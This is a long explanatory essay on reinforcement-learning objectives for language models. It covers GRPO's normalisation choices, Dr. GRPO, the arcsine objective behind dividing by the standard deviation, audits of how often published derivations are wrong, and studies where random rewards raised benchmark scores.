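DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, which had only learned to continue text. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by response length may explain part of the growth. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead and doesn't divide by σ.

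The Dr. GRPO paper compares Dr. GRPO with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with each method. At first, responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began rising more slowly, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's largely stopped. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with similar accuracy. The paper shows this comparison only as curves. The two methods also differ in both divisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

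The paper's best-known number, 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, comes from a different experiment. Liu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs, raising its score from 16.7%. They did not report a matching run with ordinary GRPO, so the gain does not measure the benefit of removing the divisions.

Their measurements of R1-Zero itself fit the length explanation less well. On 500 MATH questions, its correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model, and its incorrect ones averaged 8,206, compared with 1,039. Both grew about eightfold, although the length division favours shorter correct answers. The comparison is rough because training turned many wrong answers into right ones, probably on harder questions that need more steps. Still, something other than the division must have lengthened the correct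 responses.

Liu and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that longer responses mean better reasoning. The base model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. When they sampled 100 responses per question from R1-Zero, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it in nearly half of the cases.

### The same division in PPO code

PPO's formula for language models adds up the terms for all the tokens without dividing by the length. Liu and colleagues checked the PPO code in five open-source projects (TRL, OpenRLHF, veRL, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five do divide by the length, a mismatch that predates GRPO.

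They suspect that dividing by length is a habit carried over from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so the division only rescales the loss. Responses vary in length, so dividing by length changes their relative weights.

The audit also found GRPO's length division in the code of SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which both reported that responses grew longer under PPO. Their results therefore do not show that the growth happens without the division.

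### Other ways to average, and how long answers should be

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to a common replacement, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Wrong answers are usually longer than right ones, so this gives them more influence on the update. Huang and colleagues call this a bias, but the policy gradient has the same property, because a longer response has more token terms in its log-probability. The extra influence may make training less stable, but the method departs from expected reward only because the total varies from group to group.

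Their own method averages tokens separately over the right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of responses. They compared the three rules with two models and two sets of training questions, keeping the division by σ throughout. Average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training was:

| Model and training set | Per response (GRPO) | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
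| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's rule beats per-token averaging in three of the four rows, but per-token averaging does better in three of the four when they are compared by peak accuracy during training. Huang and colleagues conclude that per-token averaging suits the 7B model, whose responses vary more in length, and that GRPO's rule suits the smaller model, whose wrong answers are much longer than its right ones. The results fit that pattern only loosely, and many of the differences are about a percentage point or less.

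Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found the problem that Liu and colleagues predicted, but only in one of two models. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's length division, its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones and training was unstable. A 1.5B model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs trained stably. Before much training, the relative spread of response lengths for the same question was 1.10 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, so the division weighted the first model's responses far more unevenly.

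Removing the division does not by itself produce the best length. With per-token averaging, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 and used over 12,000 tokens per response. Adding a length penalty raised the score to 24.7% and cut responses to about 6,600 tokens. However, when Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, the most common answer kept getting more accurate as responses grew longer. This happened even where the accuracy of individual answers had levelled off or fallen because they had become more scattered.

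Dividing by length is hard to defend as part of the objective, because it reduces the penalty for a mistake when the answer is long. Judging by the table, it may still help steady training.

### The arcsine objective

Dividing by the standard deviation has a cleaner interpretation. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. In a large group, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Without the length division, the update for the question is then

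∇p / √( p(1 − p) ) = ∇[ 2·arcsin(√p) ]

The equality follows from the chain rule. The derivative of arcsin(z) is 1/√(1 − z²), which equals 1/√(1 − p) at z = √p. The derivative of √p is 1/(2√p). Twice their product is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The division therefore replaces the average of p over questions with the average of 2·arcsin(√p).

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive this result. Davis and Recht also show that, for a group of any size, the expected update is the gradient of some function of p, which approaches the arcsine form as the group grows. Unlike the length division, this division therefore always leaves the update with an objective.

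Both objectives are highest when the model answers every question correctly, so they conflict only when doing better on one question means doing worse on another. Suppose a change in the parameters raises the success rate on one question from 90% to 100% and lowers it on another from 70% to 50%. Average success falls from 80% to 75%. But 2·arcsin(√p) rises by 0.64 for the first question and falls by only 0.41 for the second, so the change increases GRPO's objective.

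### Whether extreme questions dominate

Liu and colleagues call the effect of this division a difficulty bias, because it gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further, saying that these questions get larger advantages than those the model gets right about half the time. It recommends Dr. GRPO when updates "seem dominated by the easiest prompts".

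The arithmetic does not support the stronger version. If a fraction μ of a group's answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ and each wrong one has −μ/σ. Let s₊ and s₋ be the average of ∇log π over the right and wrong answers. The update for the question, again without the length division, is

[ μ(1 − μ)/σ ] · (s₊ − s₋) = σ · (s₊ − s₋)

because μ(1 − μ) equals σ². Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this identity for any group with both right and wrong answers. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. If s₊ − s₋ has the same size for every question, the updates compare as follows:

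| Share of answers that are right | Update with the division, relative to an even split | Update without it, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% or 10% | 60% | 36% |
| 95% or 5% | 44% | 19% |
| 99% or 1% | 20% | 4% |

Evenly split questions get the largest update with or without the division, which only narrows the gap between them and other questions. The popular account may come from looking at individual responses. When nine out of ten answers are right, the wrong one has an advantage of −3, but each right one has only 0.33. The average absolute advantage is therefore 0.6, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. The table's assumption holds exactly when each question has its own single logistic parameter. In a language model, s₊ − s₋ can vary, so some very easy or very hard questions could still have an unusually large effect.

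Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each. For very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers, which makes every advantage zero. For a problem with a 90% success rate, this happens in 43% of groups of eight.

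In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems averaged a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Part of that difference may come from larger steps, since σ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The simulation also gave each problem its own parameter, so progress on one problem could never harm another.

### Whether removing the standard deviation helps

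Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by σ as a way to set the step size. When a question's answers are evenly split between right and wrong, the slope of the success probability can change quickly, so a large step is risky. Dividing by σ makes steps relatively smaller on those questions and larger on the others. They prove a better convergence bound with the division than without it, provided σ averages less than 0.4 over training.

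A better bound does not guarantee faster training. The proof also assumes that the gradients for different questions never interact, which rules out trade-offs between questions, the only cases where the two objectives disagree. In the paper's experiments, these gradients were nearly independent at first but became less so as training went on.

The experiments give the division some support. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school problems with and without it. After 300 steps, the version with the division led by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7B model that could already solve most of its training questions, they found no clear difference over three runs.

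They also proposed a variant that samples questions in proportion to σ and then divides by σ. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of average success. This lets developers keep the adjusted step sizes without adopting the arcsine objective.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. This lead is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

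*GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5B model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Removing the division lowered average accuracy only from 30.2% to 29.3%, but it lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 0%, below the 4.7% measured before training. The arcsine derivation does not cover this case because the sum of two rewards can take more than two values.

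### An error or a choice of objective

Researchers usually justify their choice of advantage as a way to reduce noise. Davis and Recht show that this choice also determines which objective is optimised. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives roughly the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), and training only on the correct samples gives roughly log p. They see no reason to prefer any of these to plain p, but they don't call them mistakes. They compare the decision to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task.

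Dividing by the standard deviation is defensible for right-or-wrong rewards, particularly if a developer wants training to focus more on hard questions. But it is an error for a paper to present the result as an unbiased gradient of average success.

The defence is weaker when a response's reward depends on the others in its group, as with a bonus for varied answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that the division can then shift the probabilities at which training settles by up to 0.19. The 9B models trained for the paper ended within 0.01 of the predicted values. Here the division changes the final policy even when the model is trained on only one question.

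## How often published derivations are wrong

Nobody seems to have measured how often the derivation behind an alignment objective is wrong. The available evidence is indirect and comes from several audits of machine learning or mathematics papers in general, and one small survey of papers on policy gradients. These suggest that mathematical mistakes are common in published papers, but they don't show how many of those mistakes change what a training run optimises.

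### An audit of 2,500 papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the leading conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. In a first pass, the model looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. In a second pass, it discarded findings that seemed false and marked the remaining ones as "potentially substantive" if they might change a paper's results or confuse a typical reader.

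The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and only 19 papers had no flagged mistakes. It classified 54% of the mistakes as mathematical, a category that covers typos in equations as well as invalid proofs and incorrect derivations.

| | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Change over time | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 | 23.8% |
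| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025 | 36.0% |

Longer files could explain some of the rise, since a long appendix leaves more room for mistakes. NeurIPS did not require authors to put appendices in the main file until 2024–2025, so Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS check on only the first ten pages of each paper. The number of mistakes still rose, so appendices can't explain all of the increase. The main text may also have become denser.

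### From flags to genuine mistakes

The researchers examined all 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. Some of the false alarms came from misread files. In one case, the text-recognition software dropped a square root, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as an error.

They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they co-wrote. The checker found 60% of all 90 and 67% of the mathematical ones. Agreement about importance was weaker. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human reviewers marked 86 as substantive and the checker marked 76, with 62 in common.

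These figures give a rough estimate of the number of genuine mathematical mistakes that the checker found per paper:

4.66 × 0.54 × 0.83 ≈ 2.1

Dividing by 0.67, to allow for the mathematical mistakes that the checker missed, would raise the estimate to about 3.

The 83% precision is the weakest number, because all 60 papers in the sample already had at least one potentially substantive flag. About 73% of the 2,500 papers had none, and nobody checked how reliable their other flags were. The 83% also covers flags of every kind, and mathematical ones may be less reliable. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues ran a range of AI reviewers on 15 machine learning preprints and judged 67% of the mathematical flags false, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues.

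Most of the mathematical flags in Bianchi and colleagues' sample must have been genuine. If 54% of the 316 flags were mathematical, there were about 171. Even if these included all 53 false alarms, 69% were genuine, which gives 1.7 mistakes per paper. The average over all papers would fall to about 1.2 if only a third of the mathematical flags were genuine in the papers without a substantive flag. Two per paper is a reasonable central guess, and most of those mistakes are minor.

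### Wrong derivations with usable objectives

Even a serious mistake in a derivation may leave training unaffected. One of the audit's examples is an ICLR 2022 paper on few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples. The paper tries to find the most probable parameters given a small target dataset and a large source dataset. The correct formula averages a probability over all the models the source data might support and then takes the logarithm. The paper takes the logarithm before averaging. This is the mistake Lambert warns about, and it can change which parameters come out best.

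However, the paper uses only one fitted source model, so there is nothing to average and the order of the two steps doesn't matter. The derivation is invalid as written, but the objective could still be a sensible approximation. The human reviewer marked the mistake as substantive and the checker as minor, and both ratings are defensible.

An ICLR 2020 paper on control bounds the errors of a learned model by comparing two policies, one that always takes a particular action and one that picks uniformly from a continuous range. The proof divides the first policy's probability density by the second's. But the first policy puts all its probability on one point, so it has no density and the ratio doesn't exist. According to the human reviewer, this error invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

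The audit counts mistyped subscripts as mathematical mistakes, along with the errors in both papers, so its total doesn't measure how many papers misstate what their method optimises.

### The closest direct sample

The survey by Nota and Thomas comes closest to measuring how often published derivations are wrong. Two of its eight policy gradient papers (25%) made explicitly false statements about gradients. If the eight are treated as a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 65%.

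The result also depends heavily on the definition of an error. Each row below adds papers to the row above:

| What counts | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An explicitly false statement about a gradient | 2 of 8 | 3% to 65% |
| An overstated claim about the objective | 3 of 8 | 9% to 76% |
| A correct gradient followed by an update that doesn't match it, with no explanation | 5 of 8 | 24% to 91% |
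| A claim that is misleading but not strictly false | 6 of 8 | 35% to 97% |

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume eight independent papers drawn at random. These papers describe algorithms from one popular library, so they were unusually influential, and they borrow from one another. For example, the two papers with false statements describe A3C and ACKTR, a variation of A3C.

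Nota and Thomas looked for only one known confusion. The error rate they found may be too high for derivations in general, because they searched where they expected to find a problem. It may also be too low for these eight papers, which could contain other errors. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* calls the survey an incomplete review and says that researchers have often made the same mistake.

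### Audits of mathematics and theory

Papers in pure mathematics offer a comparison, since their authors and referees concentrate on proofs. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated checker on tens of thousands of mathematics preprints. The checker reported errors in 11.4% of papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% on numerical analysis, 6.1% on category theory and 3.6% on geometric topology.

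These rates deserve little weight. Rivin doesn't report a human check of the system's precision or recall, and the paper contradicts itself. The abstract gives a total of over 37,000 papers and the conclusion gives over 65,000, while the results table adds up to about 49,000. One passage puts the error rate in category theory at 0%. The checker also flagged errors in seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but in four of those cases it judged its own proof to be wrong too.

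A much smaller study gives firmer evidence. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals into Lean. In seven papers (14%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 27%), the printed theorem was false because it omitted an assumption. Almost all of these omissions were trivial. In one, which would mislead no expert, the theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a measure of size. The bound fails at ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is zero, so the theorem needs the condition that ℓ is at least 2.

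The 50 papers were mostly those whose theorems are easiest to state in Lean, so the 14% may not apply to the whole journal. Browning and colleagues checked only the theorems' statements, not their proofs. Other groups have since submitted complete Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, with the missing assumptions restored.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, surveyed computer science authors who ran an AI checker on their papers before submitting them. Among respondents from STOC, a theory conference, 11.6% said the tool had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. The figure was 35.4% for ICML, a machine learning conference. The researchers suggest that ICML papers are less rigorous because ICML is not a theory conference.

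*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, clarifies that the 35.4% figure covers only papers containing theory. One ICML author wrote that the tool had helped to fix "mathematical contradictions in objective functions". Authors chose whether to use the tool, and the survey drew only 869 responses for about 4,500 papers. Those whose papers had a serious error may have been more inclined to answer. The errors were in drafts, and authors could correct them before anyone else read the papers.

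The ICML figure and Bianchi and colleagues' range of 24% to 36% measure different things, so it means little that the figure falls near the top of the range. The ICML figure counts drafts whose authors spent an hour on a repair, while the range counts published papers that an AI checker flagged, sometimes over a table or a sentence.

### Which errors come to light

The well-documented errors are in well-known methods such as Adam, GRPO and the A3C family, but this may be because well-known methods are checked more often. Suppose 100 famous papers and 900 obscure ones each have a 10% chance of containing a wrong derivation, and someone checks half of the famous papers but only 1% of the obscure ones. The checks would find about five errors in the famous papers and one in the obscure ones, even though the obscure papers contain about 90 of the 100 errors.

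A list of known errors also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many derivations were checked to find them. A researcher who checks a derivation and finds it correct has little to publish. Recent tests of AI checkers often start from known errors too. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) tested a Lean-based system on three published statistics papers chosen because corrections existed. The system found the known error in all three, which is good evidence about the system but doesn't show how many statistics papers are wrong.

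Errors can also persist in well-known papers. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) describes a false proposition in a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by the economist Tirole. The error went unnoticed for about 40 years, although the paper has more than 2,000 citations. Toda, who helped to find it, then asked several AI models whether the proposition was correct. At first they all answered that it was, at least in substance, and they found the flaw only after Toda steered them toward it. Automated audits may therefore undercount the deepest errors while overcounting small ones.

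Copying further complicates the count because a single misunderstanding, such as the one about K3's gradient, can appear in dozens of papers. A rate per paper would count it dozens of times, a rate per method would count it once, and a rate per training run would depend on which libraries developers use.

### How to measure the rate

In the talk *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, Udell (2026) says that estimating how common errors are requires representative sampling and a more exhaustive reference audit. Udell's project produced 1,105 candidate findings in 50 papers, but Udell doesn't offer this total as an error rate because experts have not yet judged the findings. In one paper, a proof uses Euclidean distance while the code adds up absolute differences, which turns a predicted decrease into an increase.

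For alignment objectives, researchers would first list every paper from a fixed period that proposes a training objective for language models and derives a loss or update from it. The list should include preprints and company reports, since the PPO paper seems to have appeared only as a preprint. They would then draw papers at random, perhaps sampling famous ones at a higher rate and correcting for that afterwards. If a quarter of the sampled papers had errors, a sample of 100 would give an interval of about 17% to 35%, and a sample of 300 about 20% to 30%.

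The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as misleading. A workable test is whether a careful reader who trusted the paper would be wrong about which quantity the training run maximises or minimises. Under that test, these would count:

- a false claim that an update is the gradient of the stated objective, or that a loss has the same optimum
- an unstated assumption that fails in the paper's own setting
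- a true statement about an estimate's value that the paper uses to justify its gradient
- released code that optimises something other than the published formula

An approximation that the paper openly describes would not count, and neither would an obvious misprint, such as the missing minus sign in Ziegler and colleagues' reward-model loss. A valid derivation for a badly chosen reward wouldn't count either, because the reader would know exactly what the training maximises.

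Some cases would remain borderline, such as the DPO paper's claim to optimise the same objective as RLHF, which it proves only for unrestricted policies. Reviewers should record such cases separately. She and Wang's categories would help because they separate false conclusions, faulty arguments for conclusions that may be true, missing assumptions, uncovered cases and ambiguous definitions. For each confirmed error, reviewers should also work out whether it changes the optimum, only the path toward it, or neither.

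Two specialists should judge each paper independently, and its authors should have a chance to reply, because auditors also make mistakes. When Browning and colleagues had AI models audit their Lean translations, the models found errors in 11 of them, more than the number of papers with missing assumptions (seven). *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its first estimate, that 17% of the references in 50 AI survey papers were untraceable, because the software had garbled some references while extracting them.

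Planted errors would show how many real ones the specialists miss, and derivations already verified in Lean would show how often they raise false alarms. Let f be the share of papers that the specialists flag, s the share of wrong derivations that they catch, and e the share of sound ones that they wrongly flag. If p is the true error rate, then f = s·p + e·(1 − p), so

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

If the specialists flag 30% of the papers, catch 67% of the wrong derivations and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, the true error rate is about 40%. An AI checker could do the first pass, but people would still have to check a random sample of the papers it cleared.

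Such a survey looks affordable. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper. A full translation into Lean costs more. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, puts it at about a week's quota on a $200-a-month AI subscription for one paper in economics and computation, so 300 papers would cost roughly $14,000. The specialists' time would cost more than that, because Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the conclusion describes what the training code does.

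## Were good results credited to the wrong theory?

When a method works well, readers tend to trust the derivation that came with it. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, warned about this before most of the language-model cases arose. One trend they criticise is the failure to identify where improvements come from. They cite gains in language modelling that researchers had credited to complex new network designs. Melis and colleagues traced these gains to better tuning of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design from 1997, did best.

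Lipton and Steinhardt call another trend "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers rather than to clarify. One of their examples is the Adam paper, which is about training neural networks but gives a theorem for convex losses. The proof was also wrong. They criticise their own work too, and Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising him to add more equations to a draft because reviewers take them as a sign of technical depth.

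### The cases compared

| Method | Claim | What happened instead | Did it work anyway? | Effect of the repair | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grathwohl and colleagues' baseline, continuous actions | Less noise, no added bias | Bugs made the comparison unfair | No better than an ordinary baseline | The gain disappeared | The bugs |
| Q-Prop | Less noise, no added bias | The code rescaled one of two terms | Yes | The lead over TRPO disappeared | The uneven rescaling |
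| PPO | Clipping keeps the policy ratio in a set range | Ratios left the range | Yes | TRPO caught up when given the same code changes | Mostly the code changes |
| Shaping from arbitrary advice | Advice cannot change the best policy | Bad advice changed it | With good advice | The direct fix slowed learning, but PIES worked | Good advice |
| Adam | Average regret shrinks to zero | It does not for some convex losses | Yes | AMSGrad reached a lower training loss in a preliminary study | Not the theorem, which excludes neural networks |
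| Discounted policy gradients | The update follows the discounted objective | The update need not follow any objective | Yes | Restoring the factor can hurt | Probably similarity to the undiscounted gradient |
| Reward models based on partial return | The fit recovers the reward | It recovers the advantage if people choose by regret | Usually, in simulations | Choosing the highest advantage avoids rare failures | Both have the same best actions |
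| DPO | Same optimum as RLHF | A limited network may have a different optimum | Usually | AuxDPO ranked responses better in 12 of 12 tests | Probably learning from pairs |
| KL penalty in GRPO | Penalises KL(π \|\| π_ref) | The gradient is closer to the swapped penalty's | Yes | Higher scores, perhaps partly from weaker restraint | The reward for correct answers |
| Normalisation in GRPO | Raises expected reward | Reweights questions and responses | Yes | Shorter wrong answers, mixed effects on accuracy | The reward for correct answers |

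Most of these methods worked despite the error, but the table overstates how often that happens. A method with a wrong derivation and poor results would probably never have become well known enough for anyone to audit it.

### Gains that vanish on a fair test

The pendulum result of Grathwohl and colleagues disappeared once both methods used the same advantage estimator. A comparison can also be unfair because researchers measure the starting model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including three that rewarded a model for its own confidence. In most of them, the reported accuracy before training was well below the figure in the model's official release or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the score other researchers got when they tested the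 untrained model properly.

Chandak and colleagues suspect mundane causes, such as the wrong prompt format, poor extraction of answers, a bad sampling temperature or a low limit on response length. If so, training may mainly teach the model to handle the test's format, and a better prompt could achieve the same result without training.

The comparison uses published numbers from different test set-ups. It does not include retests of the trained models, whose scores might also rise under a better set-up. It therefore shows that the papers have not established their gains, though some of the gains could be real.

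In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from their own training runs. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model popular in this research, did much worse with its official chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into turns). Without the template, the untrained model did about as well as the trained one. They concluded that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to the template.

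### Random rewards that raise scores

One of the seven papers reported a result that is hard to square with any theory of learning from rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with weaker or meaningless ones. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, started at 49.4% and rose under all of them:

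| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues also found that two published methods that train with very little supervision worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit it with a gain that a random reward would also have produced.

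The coin-toss result is the strangest because the reward is independent of the response. Every policy has the same expected reward, so the true policy gradient is zero. Something other than the stated objective must have changed the model, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

After pretraining but before coin-toss training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on those answers and 28.0% on the rest. Coin-toss training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Without that training, making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points to 64.4%, compared with a gain of 21.4 points from coin-toss training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

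Code explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful patterns, such as less repetition.

**Clipping.** A preference for code explains why a change in the model's habits could help, but not why a coin toss would cause that change. Shao and colleagues point to the clipping that GRPO inherits from PPO. Clipping removes the gradient once a token's probability ratio ρ has left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that its advantage favours. With a coin toss, positive and negative advantages are equally common, so the average push on the token is:

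- downward if ρ is above 1.2
- zero if ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2
- upward if ρ is below 0.8

Clipping therefore tends to return a token to its old probability, but it treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push it up but never down. Clipping can push a token with an old probability of 0.1 in either direction, because its limits are 0.08 and 0.12. Over many updates, this difference could make already likely behaviour more likely.

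Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this by comparing algorithms. With random rewards, two methods designed to follow the true gradient left Qwen's accuracy flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start. Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways and did not see the same improvement in 650 steps, although accuracy rose or fell by chance in further runs without clipping. The exact mechanism was left to future work in 2025, but Shao and colleagues made clipping their main explanation in a February 2026 revision.

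Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject that explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence than their calculation that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The ordinary part is random noise, which partly cancels over time. After n steps, noise adds up to about √n times one step, while a steady push adds up to n times one step. A steady push one seventeenth as large would match the noise after about 290 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300.

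Chen and colleagues instead argue that random rewards do less damage to strong models because these models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Suppose n of 16 answers are right. Correct rewards would give the right answers a total advantage of n(16 − n)/16, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce that total by the same amount on average, so the expected advantage is zero for any n. A model with 14 right answers loses less than one with 8 (1.75 against 4) only because it had less advantage to lose. This can explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

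**Leaked test questions.** Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. On a newer test from May 2025, its completion rate was zero. Many of the MATH-500 problems were evidently in its pretraining data, so random rewards might help it retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by tracing the retrieval of memorised answers to particular layers of the model.

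Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This is strong evidence that leaked questions inflated the MATH-500 results, but newer experiments show that leakage can't be the only cause.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on generated problems too. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining and the other from early in the next phase, which used more task-focused data. When the responses came from the earlier version, the later one improved by 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one by 0.6. In the best run, the later version went from 13.5%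 to 80.0%. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

The gap between the best run and the average matters as much as the gap between the two versions. Random updates occasionally push a model toward a skill it has but rarely uses, and a paper that reports one lucky run can make this look like a reliable method. The explanations are partly compatible, because clipping or chance may move the model while its habits and memorised answers determine whether its score rises. How much clipping contributes remains disputed.

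### Alignment losses after equal tuning

The tuning problem also occurs in preference learning. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to DPO, often with a derivation that explains why the new loss should work better. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight such losses with equal care. They started every method from a model already trained to follow instructions, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each.

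GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with reference summaries. Before preference training, the model won 35.6% of the comparisons. After training with seven of the eight losses, it won between 90.2% and 92.6%, a spread that chance could explain with only 500 posts. DPO scored 91.2%, and IPO, whose derivation addresses DPO's tendency to overfit, scored 91.4%. The eighth loss, ASFT, scored 87.2%. Tuning β had raised that score by 43.4 points, so a comparison without tuning could have made ASFT look far worse than it is.

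The losses differed more when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Models trained with the four losses that compare the two responses in a pair won 19.0–21.5% of the time, versus 13.5–17.3% for the four that separately raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. All four pairwise losses also did better with Mistral 7B, but the pattern was unclear with a 3B model.

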